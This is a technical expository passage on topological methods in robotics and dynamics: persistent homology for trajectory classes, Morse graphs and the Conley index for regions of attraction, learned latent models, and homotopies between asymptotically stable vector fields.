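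In two-dimensional worlds, the method failed when the samples were too sparse. With 1,000 samples in a square of side 512, triangles covered a thin obstacle, so the program could not separate the paths on either side of it. With 10,000 samples the problem disappeared.

The method also works on recorded motions alone, using the points of the trajectories as samples. The table shows the results for a Baxter robot that people guided by hand and for a person who took an object from a PR2 robot and put it on a table.

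| Motion | Dimensions | Trajectories | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter moves one arm from above its head to its torso | 3 | 97 | 3 at 8 cm, 2 from about 8.4 cm |
| Baxter lifts an object to one of two heights | 6 | 18 | 2 over a wide range |
| Baxter turns an object, with one arm in front of a bar or behind it | 6 | 40 | 2 over a wide range |
| Person goes straight to the table or stops at another table first | 3 | 7 | 2 from about 16 to 21 cm |
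| Person turns left or right to reach the table | 3 | 18 | 4 at 15 cm, 2 from 23 to 35 cm |

The classes match what a person would call different ways of doing the task. In the last experiment, the extra classes at 15 cm included runs in which the person dropped the object or put it on the floor first. But in several of these experiments, no obstacle separated the classes. The holes were places where nobody happened to move, so one more demonstration through the middle could have merged two classes.

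### Uncertain obstacles

A robot's map often gives the probability that each spot is occupied. Planners usually pick one threshold and treat every spot below it as free. A low threshold can block good routes, while a high one can send the robot into a wall. In *Persistent Homology for Path Planning in Uncertain Environments*, Bhattacharya, Ghrist and Kumar (2015) instead try a hundred thresholds and represent each class of routes by a bar spanning the thresholds at which it exists. The planner then chooses the class with the longest bar.

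At each threshold, a graph search finds the shortest path in every class, using winding numbers modulo 2 to tell the classes apart. Circling an obstacle two extra times doesn't change a path's class, so the number of classes is finite, at 2ⁿ for n obstacles. As the threshold rises, obstacles shrink, split or vanish. When one vanishes, classes merge. The program then keeps the bar of the old path closest to the new shortest path and ends the other bars. Processing a map of 400 by 320 cells took about 246 seconds.

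Noise can create many small obstacles, and each doubles the number of classes. For a noisy indoor map of 188 by 142 cells, the program ignored obstacles smaller than 5% of the map's size and skipped thresholds that still left more than seven obstacles. The calculation took 129 seconds. Many short bars remained, but the longest ones corresponded to plausible routes.

The start of a bar is a better guide to safety than its length. In one example from Bhattacharya, Ghrist and Kumar, a faint bridge joins two likely obstacles and blocks the class with the longest bar at the strictest thresholds. Two other classes exist at those thresholds but have shorter bars because they merge with others at lenient thresholds, which does not make them any less safe. Suppose one route is open from a threshold of 0.02 and merges at 0.7, and another is open only from 0.1 but lasts to 1. The second has the longer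 bar, but a cautious robot should probably take the first.

### Sorting trajectories for a controller

An optimiser that plans a drone's flight needs a good first guess, which a network can learn to provide from earlier solutions. If those solutions pass an obstacle on different sides, the network may average them into a useless path, as the imitation network in the previous section did. Merkt and colleagues therefore sort the solutions by route and train a separate network on each group.

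The method builds the filtration from distances between short segments of the trajectories, and sets the distance between successive segments of the same trajectory to zero so that each trajectory stays connected. It then ranks the loop bars by length and counts them until one is shorter than 0.1 or less than 80% as long as the one before. The number of groups is the number of counted bars plus one. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each trajectory to a group based on distances between whole trajectories.

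For a cart that swings a pole upright, the barcode had one long loop bar, so the trajectories formed two groups, one for each direction of swing. The average control signal across all solutions was close to zero because the two directions cancelled. For a simulated drone flying around three crossed cylinders, 5,535 trajectories gave five loop bars and six groups. The calculation took 18.9 seconds with positions alone and 22.0 seconds with all 12 state variables.

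The researchers then tried four ways of starting the drone's optimiser from 500 new positions. It succeeded 2.4% of the time with no learned guess, 17.2% with a single network and 26.4% with an average of the nearest stored solutions. With separate networks for the six groups, plus another to choose between them, it succeeded 99.8% of the time. The single network had almost as many parameters as all the separate ones combined, so size does not explain the difference. None of the other three methods grouped the trajectories, so the experiment shows that separating the routes helps, but not that persistent homology separates them better than a simpler clustering method would.

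The rule for counting groups can also fail. Two pillars side by side across the robot's way make two holes and three direct routes, as the rule predicts. If one pillar stands behind the other, there are still two holes but four routes, because the robot can pass each pillar on either side.

The choice of coordinates also affects how clearly a hole shows up. Merkt and colleagues planned 100 motions for a humanoid robot reaching over or under a horizontal bar. The single hole stood out much more clearly when they described the arm by its position relative to the surroundings than when they used joint angles.

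### The 0-persistence exponent

Krishnamoorthy and Thompson use the connected pieces, not the loops, to measure chaos. They take two trajectories that start close together, pool all their points into one set Z, and count the pieces β₀(ε) as the joining distance ε grows. They expect periodic trajectories to leave few pieces after the first merges, because the points lie close together, and chaotic ones to keep merging over a wider range of distances. They define the 0-persistence exponent as

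β_exp = −lim_(ε→∞) (1/ε) ln(β₀(ε)/β₀(ε₁)),

where ε₁ is the smallest distance used.

Taken literally, this limit is zero for every finite set of points. With 4,000 points, the count β₀ can fall only from 4,000 to 1, so −ln β₀ stays between −8.3 and 0 while ε grows without bound. The quantity actually computed is the slope of a straight line fitted to −ln β₀ over a chosen range of distances. This slope depends on the range, on how densely the trajectories are sampled, and on the unit of length. It is also a rate per unit of distance, whereas a Lyapunov exponent is a rate per unit of time.

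In experiments on the Lorenz system, Krishnamoorthy and Thompson varied one parameter from 90 to 103 in steps of 0.1 and averaged over 30 pairs of trajectories at each value. Noise of up to 2.5% changed the fitted slope much less than it changed the estimated Lyapunov exponent. A stretch of periodic motion near 100.1 was also clearer in the slope. On the Rössler system, noise of up to 0.25% again changed the slope less than the exponent, and the periodic stretches showed up in both measures.

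They also tested a video of a chemical reaction that alternates between periodic and chaotic behaviour. They reduced the video to one series of concentrations and used sliding windows of four readings. With up to 20% noise added, the normalised Lyapunov exponent ranged from 0.886 to 1 and the 0-persistence exponent from 0.976 to 1.

Resistance to noise is useful only if the measure also detects chaos, since noise would not affect a constant either. To check this, Krishnamoorthy and Thompson converted both measures into yes-or-no classifications, trying 49 pairs of cut-offs for each system. They found significant agreement in both systems, with correlations above 0.5. This is encouraging, but they did not fix the cut-offs in advance, and their standard of comparison was the estimated Lyapunov exponent.

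The theorems are weaker than the experiments. One theorem is that a positive Lyapunov exponent implies a 0-persistence exponent of at least zero. But the number of pieces cannot rise as ε grows, so the exponent is at least zero for any data, chaotic or not. Another, a stability theorem, limits how far noise can shift the curve β₀(ε) sideways, but not how much noise can change its slope. In the hexagon, the count drops from 6 to 1 at ε = 1, so the average rate over the range from 0 to 1.02 is 1.76. If every point moves outward by 0.05, the drop comes at ε = 1.05, and the rate over the same range is zero.

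### A spiral run backwards

In the system ẋ = −0.1x − y, ẏ = x − 0.1y, the trajectory from (1, 0) spirals inward and is 0.135 from the origin after 20 units of time. The function V = x² + y² satisfies V̇ = −0.2V, so the origin is asymptotically stable. Reversing every velocity gives ẋ = 0.1x + y, ẏ = −x + 0.1y. From the first trajectory's endpoint, the reversed system retraces the spiral outward to (1, 0). It has V̇ = 0.2V, so the origin is unstable.

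If we record a trajectory and its time reversal at the same regular intervals, we get the same set of points in opposite orders. The distances between the points are the same, so the barcodes are identical in every dimension. Even with better sampling, less noise or more computing power, we therefore cannot use these barcodes to tell a stable system from an unstable one that follows the same path in reverse.

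Sliding windows do not help distinguish a recording from its reversal, because reversing the order of the readings inside each window leaves the distances between windows unchanged. Adding velocity to the state does not help either, because reversal flips the sign of every velocity, which also preserves distances. Adding time as an extra coordinate fails for the same reason.

The 0-persistence exponent also cannot distinguish trajectories from the same trajectories run backwards. Two neighbouring inward spirals approach each other at a rate of 0.1, and when both run backwards they separate at that rate. The Lyapunov exponent changes from −0.1 to 0.1, but the pooled points are the same, so the 0-persistence exponent does not change.

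Using the order of the points solves this. V falls from sample to sample in one recording and rises in the other. This distinguishes the two runs, but it proves nothing about other starting states.

### When a barcode reveals the route

A barcode of visited states usually does not reveal a trajectory's homotopy class. If a robot passes a pillar once on its way to a door, its path is an arc with no loop. Passing on the other side gives the mirror image, which has the same barcode. If we pool one run from each side, the barcode shows a loop but not which run went left. The loop may also surround only empty floor that neither run crossed. *Topological Trajectory Clustering with Relative Persistent Homology* therefore treats trajectory data and a model of the environment as two alternative sources of topological information.

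To learn about homotopy classes, we need samples of the free space and must also locate each path within the complex, as Pokorny and colleagues do. Suppose every free position is within r of a sample, so that the balls of radius r around the samples cover the free space and possibly parts of obstacles. Any deformation that avoids the obstacles then stays inside the balls, so two paths in different classes inside the balls are also in different homotopy classes in the free space. If the balls cover a thin obstacle, the program may miss a real difference between two routes, but it won't report a false one. A gap in the samples can produce a false difference, because the program treats the gap as an obstacle.

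Two paths can be in the same homology class without being homotopic, because homology ignores the order of the turns. It would therefore miss the tangled loop around two pillars from the previous section. Counting modulo 2 loses even more information, since a robot that circles a pillar twice before going to the door gets the same result as one that goes there directly.

### Persistent homotopy

Persistent homotopy tracks how the homotopy classes of loops change with scale. In principle it could detect the tangled loop, but it is far harder to compute than persistent homology. Homology with arithmetic modulo 2 produces vector spaces, and a sequence of finite-dimensional vector spaces indexed by scale always splits into separate intervals, which are the bars. Homotopy classes of loops form a group in which the order of multiplication usually matters, and a sequence of such groups generally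 has no barcode. Even deciding whether one loop can shrink to a point is an instance of the word problem from the previous section.

Bhattacharya, Ghrist and Kumar say this difficulty is why persistent homology, rather than persistent homotopy, became a standard tool. Pokorny and colleagues likewise knew of no method efficient enough for the large complexes that arise in robotics. They suggest counting modulo a large prime instead of modulo 2 to make somewhat finer distinctions. This would distinguish a path that circles a pillar twice from one that does not, but the tangled loop would still count as zero.

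## Finding every long-run behaviour with Morse graphs and the Conley index

A Morse graph records the direction of motion, which a barcode does not. Its nodes are regions where a system might stay or keep returning, and its arrows are possible movements between them. The graph covers every state in a chosen box, so it can reveal previously unknown attractors, whereas most of the Lyapunov methods in earlier sections start from a known equilibrium. The Conley index helps establish which regions contain trajectories that never leave.

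### From cells to a graph

Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to robot controllers in *Morse Graphs*, which they describe as the first such application. Their version doesn't require the controller's equations, only a way to run the system from a chosen state for a short time T. Let f be the map from each state to the state a time T later.

We first divide the box into equal cells and run the system for one step from every cell corner. Around each end state we draw a ball of radius Ld/2, where d is a cell's diagonal length and L is a Lipschitz constant for f. Every state in a cell is within d/2 of some corner, so its end state is inside one of the balls. We then draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that one of its balls touches. A missing arrow proves that no state moves from the first cell to the second in one step, but an arrow doesn't prove that any state does,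 because the balls usually cover more than the true end states.

Next, we contract the cycles. Two cells belong to the same component if arrows lead from each to the other, possibly through other cells. Robert Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in time proportional to the number of cells and arrows. The components that contain at least one arrow become the nodes of the Morse graph, and motion can recur only inside them.

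A node with no arrows to other nodes contains an attractor. A cell belongs to that attractor's region of attraction if the arrows from it lead to no other node, because every trajectory must eventually keep returning to some of the finitely many cells, and those cells always belong to a node. If trajectories can leave the box, an extra node represents the outside.

### An example with eight cells

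Let f multiply the state x by 2.5 and then clip the result to the interval [−2.5, 2.5]. The fixed points are −2.5, 0 and 2.5. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.25, 0.625, 1.5625 and then 2.5, where it stays. Every positive state ends at 2.5 and every negative state at −2.5.

We divide the interval from −4 to 4 into eight cells of width 1. With L = 2.5 and d = 1, the balls have radius 1.25. Both corners of cell 6, which runs from 1 to 2, move to 2.5. The ball there extends from 1.25 to 3.75 and touches cells 6, 7 and 8. In cell 5, the corner at 0 stays where it is, and its ball touches cells 3 to 6. The corner at 1 moves to 2.5, so its ball adds cells 7 and 8.

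| Cells | States | Arrows from each cell lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | −4 to −1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | −1 to 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 1 to 4 | 6, 7, 8 |

The Morse graph has three nodes. Cells 4 and 5 form one, which has arrows to the other two, formed by cells 1 to 3 and cells 6 to 8. So there is an attractor on each side, and every state below −1 or above 1 is certain to end up in the attractor on its side. The graph does not determine where the states between −1 and 1, a quarter of the box, end up.

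Cells of width 0.1 reduce the undecided part to the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, which is 5% of the box. They also show that the upper attractor is between 2.3 and 2.7. But two false nodes appear. The corner at 0.1 moves to 0.25, and the ball around 0.25 reaches down to 0.125. The cell from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore has an arrow to itself, although every state in it leaves in one step. The cell from −0.2 to −0.1 has a false arrow to itself for the same reason.

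The graph also depends on our estimate of L. If we overestimate L as 3 on the original grid, the balls from cell 6 reach the edge of cell 5, and all eight cells merge into a single node, so the graph is useless, though still correct. If we underestimate L, arrows may be missing and the conclusions may be false.

### Attracting blocks and their tolerance

Any set of cells that no arrow leaves is an attracting block, a closed region that f maps into its own interior. In the example, f maps the interval from 1 to 4 to 2.5, so cells 6, 7 and 8 form an attracting block. A state in a block never leaves it, so the block contains an attractor.

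Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025), in *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, define the tolerance of a block N as the largest ν for which every point within ν of f(N) is in N. The interval from 1 to 4 has a tolerance of 1.5, because f maps all of it to 2.5, which is 1.5 from either end. If a learned map differs from f by less than 1.5 everywhere, the interval is also an attracting block for the learned map. The fixed point has no such tolerance, since an error of 0.1 can move it from 2.5 to 2.6.

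These conclusions apply to the state at times T, 2T, 3T and so on. In between, a trajectory may leave the block and return, so for a robot arm near a wall we would also have to check the intermediate times.

### What the Conley index proves

The Conley index concerns trajectories that stay in an attracting block N₁ and never enter another attracting block N₀ inside it. To compute it, we shrink N₀ to a single point, find the holes and separate pieces of the resulting shape, and work out what f does to them. We don't count the piece that contains that point. The index is trivial if applying f enough times removes everything we counted.

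In the eight-cell example, let N₁ be the whole box and N₀ the union of the two outer blocks. Shrinking N₀ to a point joins the ends of the interval from −1 to 1 to form a loop. The map f stretches this loop and wraps it once around itself, so the loop's image can't be contracted to a point however many times f is applied, and the index is non-trivial.

A non-trivial index proves that some trajectory stays in the middle. If none did, every state there would enter the outer blocks within some fixed number of steps. Applying f that many times would then send the entire loop to the single point, which is impossible because the loop's image still goes around once. The trajectory that stays is the fixed point at 0, which simulations from random starting states would almost certainly miss.

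A trivial index does not show whether any trajectory stays in a region. If N₀ is only the upper block, shrinking it to a point creates no loop, so the rest of the box has a trivial index even though it contains two fixed points, −2.5 and 0. The false node between 0.1 and 0.2 also has a trivial index, but no trajectory stays there. Dividing a doubtful node into smaller cells can help, because if the node then disappears, no trajectory stayed in it.

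The index gives another proof that, in a room with a pillar, a controller can't bring a robot to the door from every starting point. Suppose the robot's motion is continuous and keeps it inside the room and away from the pillar, so that the free floor is an attracting block, and suppose a small disc around the door is another. Shrinking the disc to a point leaves the loop around the pillar, and continuous motion carries that loop to another loop around the pillar. The index is therefore non-trivial, so some trajectory never reaches the door. The Morse graph doesn't show which side of the pillar the other trajectories take, because reflecting the room leaves the graph's nodes and arrows unchanged.

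### Tests on robot controllers

Vieira and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a pendulum, an acrobot (a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint) and a car that cannot reverse. To approximate the true region of attraction, they ran each controller for a long time from a very fine grid of starting states. They compared the method with the Lyapunov network of Richards and colleagues. The table gives the share of the true region that each method found and the number of simulation steps it used.

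| System and controller | Region found, Lyapunov network | Region found, Morse graph | Steps, Lyapunov network | Steps, Morse graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear | 97.54% | 97.49% | 667 million | 6.6 million |
| Pendulum, learned | 30.18% | 98.5% | 342 million | 6.6 million |
| Acrobot, linear | 89.06% | 96.36% | 5.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Acrobot, learned then linear | 13.79% | 98.75% | 533 million | 2.1 billion |
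| Car, linear | 7.55% | 0% | 9.9 million | 520 million |
| Car, hand-designed | 10.23% | 86.69% | 37.5 million | 13 million |
| Car, learned | 91.47% | 100% | 705 million | 520 million |

The Morse graph's lead was largest for the acrobot's combined controller, at 85 percentage points, followed by the hand-designed car controller at 76 and the learned pendulum controller at 68. For the car with a linear controller, the grid was so coarse that most cells merged, as in the example with L = 3, and the only attractor the method reported filled 74% of the state space. That result is uninformative, but the other methods made a worse mistake by including starting states from which the car leaves the permitted area.

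A coarse grid can also make a long detour look like a cycle. The learned car controller sometimes arrives near its goal with the wrong heading and drives a loop to correct it. On a coarse grid, the attractor appeared as a large ring. A finer grid separated these loops from true recurrence and gave a smaller attractor that contained the goal.

The graph can help engineers combine controllers. The hand-designed car controller did not work from every starting state, so the researchers picked a second goal inside its region of attraction and aimed another copy of the controller at it. The second copy worked from all the states where the first had failed, and the researchers used another Morse graph to confirm that the two together covered the whole state space.

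None of these results is proven, because the researchers had only an estimate of L. They recommend testing more points inside each cell when no firm bound on L is available.

The number of simulation steps is a serious obstacle for a physical robot. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues reduced it in *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to a small set of short runs. They used that uncertainty instead of a Lipschitz constant to enlarge the images. For the learned car controller, 10,000 steps were enough to find the whole region, compared with 520 million before.

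This saving can lead to errors. On a lunar lander, the method wrongly included between 1% and 22% of the state space in the region of attraction. The lander's goal is a line of states and not an attractor, so it violates the method's assumptions. For the pendulum with a linear controller, 900 extra runs near and inside the region removed all the false inclusions and raised the confidence level from 12.5% to 95%. But that level applies to the centre of each cell separately. The chance that the whole graph is right may be much lower, since one missing arrow can separate two regions that belong together.

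### What a learned model preserves

Suppose we train a network on data from an unknown map and then study the network. Gameiro and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that some facts about the true map cannot be learned in this way. For a number θ near 1, define

f_θ(x) = 0 for x ≤ 1/2,
f_θ(x) = 2x − 1 for 1/2 ≤ x ≤ (θ + 1)/2,
f_θ(x) = θ for larger x.

If θ is below 1, the only fixed point is 0. If θ = 1, the fixed points are 0 and 1, and if θ is above 1, they are 0, 1 and θ. Let the true map be f₁. The maps with θ = 0.999 and θ = 1.001 are both within 0.001 of it everywhere, so a network with an error of 0.001 may have one fixed point or three. However small we make the error, we can't learn the true map's number of fixed points from the network.

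The difference affects where trajectories end. Under the true map, a state that starts at 1.5 moves to 1 and stays there. With θ = 0.999 it moves to 0.999, then 0.998, then 0.996, doubling its distance from 1 at each step, and reaches 0 after 11 steps.

The main theorem of Gameiro and colleagues shows that a coarser description can be learned. A Morse representation is a finite list of separate sets in which motion can continue for ever, together with the directions in which trajectories pass between them. A system usually has many Morse representations, and we choose one according to the level of detail we want. The theorem assumes that f is continuous and maps its state space into the interior of that space, and that the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. If the network's largest error ρ is small enough, we can use the network to compute a Morse graph whose nodes, after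 suitable grouping, match the chosen representation. We can also compute the Conley index of each set in that representation.

In the example, we can choose the representation consisting of the fixed points 0 and 1, with passage from 1 to 0. A network with θ = 1.001 may give three nodes, but two of them belong together and correspond to the fixed point at 1. A network with θ = 0.999 has no fixed point there, but allowing for the error ρ gives the cell containing 1 an arrow to itself, so the node still appears. In both cases the index at 0 is that of an attracting fixed point and the index at 1 is trivial, so the fixed point at 1 may not survive a small change.

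The proof uses the fact that a Morse representation corresponds to a finite collection of attracting blocks, each with a positive tolerance. Suppose ρ and the cell size are both less than a quarter of the smallest tolerance and below a second limit that depends on how quickly f varies. Then the network's graph contains a matching set of cells for each block. No arrow leaves this set, and it is an attracting block for f that contains the same attractor as the original block.

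The theorem gives no usable value for ρ. Gameiro and colleagues see no way to obtain a sharp value from finite data, because the boundaries between regions of attraction can be extremely intricate. In practice f is unknown, so its Morse representations and the tolerances of its blocks are unknown too.

An independent bound on the network's error would solve much of this problem. Zhou and colleagues calculated one for their unicycle. If we enlarge the images under the network by at least that bound, the missing arrows, attracting blocks and non-trivial indices are also correct for the true system. Without a bound, we can only enlarge the images step by step and see which nodes remain. Enlarging them far enough always gives a correct graph, but if we continue, we eventually get a single node that covers everything. Gameiro and colleagues suggest that features which persist as more data arrive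 may be trustworthy, but leave the question of how far to future work.

### More variables than a grid can cover

The number of grid cells, like the number of samples in earlier sections, grows exponentially with the number of variables. One remedy is to learn the cells. In *Data-Driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning*, Gameiro, Gelb and colleagues (2025) simulate the system from many starting states until it settles, group the end states into attractors, and label each starting state with the attractor it reaches. They group the end states using the connected pieces from persistent homology. In one example with two attracting circles, two bars were much longer than the rest.

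A network then learns the labels and divides the space into far fewer cells than a regular grid would need. When the network's error on test data was low enough, the Conley indices matched those of the known attractors. However, the networks could not follow complicated boundaries, because the software for computing homology works best with cells that can be turned into cubes.

Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) compress the state instead. In *MORALS*, they train one network to encode the state as two numbers, another to reconstruct the state from them, and a third to predict how the two numbers change. They then compute the Morse graph in the two-dimensional space. They applied the method to a simulated humanoid trying to stand up (67 state variables) and to recordings of a real three-fingered hand pushing a cube (96 variables). Its predictions of success were correct 91% of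 the time for the humanoid and 90% for the hand. It identified 91% of the successful starts for the humanoid and 97% for the hand.

Both controllers succeeded from 80–90% of starting states, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A three-dimensional version of the method predicted success for every humanoid start, and 89% of those predictions were right. The two-dimensional version was therefore only two percentage points more precise than always predicting success, and it missed 9% of the successes. A test on a pendulum gives better evidence, because the controller succeeded from at most 35% of starts and 94% of the predictions of success were right. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the method's estimates are not conservative, so the regions it reports may include states that fail.

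### When a result in the compressed space holds for the full system

Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-Dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, prove a condition under which attracting blocks carry over. Let f be the full system, E the encoder and g the learned map in the compressed, or latent, space. There are two ways to get the next latent state from a full state x. We can encode x and apply g, or apply f and then encode the result. Suppose N is an attracting block for g with tolerance τ(N), and

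‖g(E(x)) − E(f(x))‖ < τ(N)

holds with some margin to spare for every full state x that E sends into N. Then the set of all those full states is an attracting block for f.

The proof is short. If E(x) is in N, then g(E(x)) is in g(N). The encoded true next state, E(f(x)), differs from g(E(x)) by less than the tolerance, so E(f(x)) is in the interior of N. The state f(x) is therefore in the interior of the set of full states that E sends into N. The theorem does not guarantee that the block is informative. An encoder that sends every state to the same point can satisfy the condition with zero error, and the resulting block is the whole state space.

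The researchers tested the condition on four systems by sampling states in each candidate block. The two Leslie models describe animal populations divided by age, and one has eight extra variables that only decay. The coral model follows 13 age classes of Mediterranean red coral. The Chafee–Infante equation, simulated with 64 variables, describes how two phases separate in an alloy. The table gives the largest mismatch and smallest tolerance found for each block, with a range where the blocks differ.

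| System | Variables | Latent dimensions | Mismatch | Tolerance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie model, fine grid | 3 | 2 | 0.23–1.07 | 0.0004–0.0005 | Fails |
| Extended Leslie model | 10 | 2 | 0.053–0.068 | 0.00005 | Fails |
| Red coral | 13 | 1 | 0.054–0.25 | 0.008 | Fails |
| Chafee–Infante | 64 | 1 | 6.1–6.6 | 0.07–0.10 | Fails |
| Chafee–Infante | 64 | 2 | 0.016–0.035 | 0.040–0.043 | No violation found |
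| Chafee–Infante | 64 | 3 | 0.0043–0.0047 | 0.023–0.024 | No violation found |

Sampling can show that the condition fails but cannot prove that it holds. Bailon and colleagues state that checking the condition in practice is either impossible or computationally intractable. They present the theorem as a reason to expect the method to work, and the method as a numerical tool.

The method often worked even where the condition failed. Earlier numerical studies of the coral model had found two stable populations, one of them extinction, and an unstable one between them. The one-dimensional latent model recovered all three with the right indices from 10,000 pairs of successive states. The encoder placed both stable populations in the correct regions, but it placed the unstable one inside an attracting block, so anyone relying on the latent model would think a population at the tipping point was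 safely on one side of it.

For the three-variable Leslie model, a direct computation found two attractors, but the latent model had three. The mismatch near the third attractor was about 500 times the tolerance, so the theorem cannot be used to determine whether the full system has such an attractor. The third attractor disappeared on a coarser grid, but that grid also changed the index of one of the genuine attractors from that of a four-step cycle to that of a two-step cycle.

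For the Chafee–Infante equation, the researchers used the regions of attraction to predict which of two stable patterns would form from each of 10,000 starting states. With one latent dimension, an average of 42.8% of predictions were correct, 0.6% were wrong and 56.6% were undecided over 15 training runs. Three dimensions gave the best results, with 60.1% correct, 0.07% wrong and 39.8% undecided. The researchers suspect that many predictions were undecided because the trajectories used for training were too short, since about a fifth of the test starts took more than twice as long to settle.

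The condition may be stricter than necessary because it requires a region to map into itself in a single step. Suppose the state circles the origin quickly and drifts inward slowly. A square around the origin is not an attracting block if the rotation carries its corners outside in one step, even though every trajectory from the square converges to the origin. The researchers propose testing larger blocks, retraining the networks on the regions that matter, and collecting more data where the graph is uncertain.

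The computation the software needs grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions, so Bailon and colleagues use at most three, although the attractor of their Chafee–Infante system has five. The software also estimates the image of each cell from its corners and adds a layer of cells as a margin. The result is not guaranteed to cover the true image, so a computed graph can be wrong even about the latent map. The theorem also covers only attracting blocks. Nobody has yet proved when a Conley index carries over from the latent map to the full system, so no theorem guarantees that an unstable state in the latent model, such as the coral's tipping point, corresponds to one in the full system.

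## Whether stability survives a continuous change of the system

Each test so far applies to one fixed system. But engineers retrain models when new data arrive or the task changes, and every training step slightly alters the rule of motion. An equilibrium that was stable before retraining may not stay stable throughout.

A homotopy between two systems is a family of rules ẋ = fₛ(x), with s running from 0 to 1, that starts at one system, ends at the other and varies continuously with both s and x. Retraining changes the weights in separate steps, but we can join successive sets of weights by straight segments to get such a family. In the robot example, a homotopy bent one path into another while the pillar stayed fixed. Here the rule changes, so all the trajectories change together. A small change in s shifts each trajectory only slightly over a fixed time, but it can abruptly change where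 the trajectory eventually ends up.

### The index of an equilibrium

In the plane, f attaches an arrow to every state. Suppose we go once counterclockwise around a closed curve on which f is never zero. The index of the region inside is the net number of counterclockwise turns the arrow makes. This is a winding number, like those used for routes, but it tracks the direction of motion instead of the robot's position. On a curve around the origin, the arrow of the field −x points at the origin and turns once counterclockwise, so the index is 1. For the saddle ẋ = x, ẏ = −y, the arrow turns once clockwise, so the index is −1. In n dimensions, the index counts how many times the arrows on a surrounding sphere cover all possible directions, with a sign for orientation. If the Jacobian at an equilibrium is invertible, the index is the sign of its determinant.

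As s changes, the directions of the arrows on the curve change continuously as long as no arrow becomes zero, which happens only when an equilibrium reaches the curve. The number of turns then cannot jump, and because it is a whole number, it stays the same. The index of a region is therefore constant as long as no equilibrium reaches its boundary.

Equilibria inside the region can still appear and vanish, because only the sum of their indices, which is the region's index, must stay the same. In one dimension, an equilibrium has index −1 if f crosses zero downwards and 1 if it crosses upwards. When w rises above 1 in the neuron ẋ = −x + tanh(wx) from the first section, the one stable equilibrium is replaced by two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them, but the indices still sum to −1 + 1 − 1 = −1.

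### Rotating a stable system until it is unstable

A constant index does not preserve stability. Take the field −x in the plane and rotate every arrow through the same angle θ:

ẋ = −x cos θ + y sin θ,
ẏ = −x sin θ − y cos θ.

Rotation does not change the arrows' lengths, so the origin remains the only equilibrium, and its index is 1 at every angle. With V = x² + y², the derivative is V̇ = −2V cos θ. Below 90°, V falls and every trajectory converges to the origin. At 90° the origin is a centre, so each state circles it at a constant distance. Beyond 90° the origin is unstable, and at 180° the field is x, so states move straight outwards. Jongeneel (2025), in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability*, uses this family, run in the opposite direction, to show how little one can infer from the index.

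In n dimensions, the field −x has index (−1)ⁿ and x has index 1, so the index distinguishes these two fields when n is odd. But in three dimensions we can rotate only two components of −x, which again destroys stability without changing the index.

### Conley's converse question

Charles Conley showed that the Conley index stays the same under a homotopy that keeps the invariant set isolated from other motion. In 1978 he asked the converse question of when such a homotopy connects two systems with the same index. Counterexamples show that sometimes no such homotopy exists. For stable equilibria, the question becomes whether we can continuously change one system into another while keeping the equilibrium asymptotically stable.

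A weaker statement, that every globally asymptotically stable system can be deformed into −x without gaining an equilibrium, has a short proof. Let φ(T, x) be the state that a trajectory from x reaches after time T. The deformation replaces the velocity at x with the average velocity over that time, (φ(T, x) − x)/T. For very small T, this is almost f(x). As T grows, φ(T, x) tends to the origin, so after rescaling the field becomes −x. The average velocity is never zero away from the origin, because V decreases along the trajectory and the state therefore cannot return to where it started. The index of the equilibrium is therefore (−1)ⁿ, the same as for −x. *Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization* (Kvalheim, 2022) extends this result from points to other attractors. If the same closed, bounded set is asymptotically stable for two systems, a homotopy near that set connects them without creating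 equilibria outside it.

The systems in between need not be stable. Jongeneel confirms stability along the average-velocity path in one dimension and for linear systems, and lists the general case as an open problem.

Jongeneel found a different path that preserves stability, but it consists of semiflows. A semiflow specifies where each state will be after any length of time, and need not come from a velocity field. The original proof left out dimension five, which later work by Kvalheim and Eduardo Sontag covered. In *Differential topology of the spaces of asymptotically stable vector fields* (2025), Kvalheim then constructed paths of smooth velocity fields. The table shows when a path exists between any two globally asymptotically stable systems on n-dimensional Euclidean space.

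| What the path may pass through | Dimensions n |
|---|---|
| Fields with a single equilibrium, stable or not | All |
| Stable semiflows | All |
| Stable smooth fields | 1, 2, 3 and all from 6 up, but not 5. The theorem does not cover 4 |
| Stable smooth fields, if both equilibria are exponentially stable | All |

For the third row, let V and W be Lyapunov functions for the systems f and g. V decreases under both f and −∇V, so it also decreases under every weighted average of the two. Every system on the straight line from f to −∇V is therefore stable. The same argument connects −∇W to g. The remaining step is to deform V into W through functions with one minimum and no other critical point. Kvalheim does this by deforming their sublevel sets, which have to be smooth balls. In the dimensions where this works, the space of stable systems is also simply connected, meaning that any loop in it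 can shrink to a single system without leaving the space.

In dimension five, the stable systems do not form one connected piece. Kvalheim proved that if they did, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture would be true. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional shape that can be continuously deformed into a sphere, in the sense of homotopy, also matches the sphere smoothly. On December 4, 2026, the AI company OpenAI disproved it with a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere. The proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

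The exotic sphere is a level set of some function V on five-dimensional space whose only critical point is its minimum. The vector fields −∇V and −x are both globally asymptotically stable. No continuous path of stable smooth fields connects them, because such a path would give a diffeomorphism between the exotic sphere and the ordinary one. OpenAI's papers also construct infinitely many exotic spheres, which would divide the stable systems into infinitely many separate pieces.

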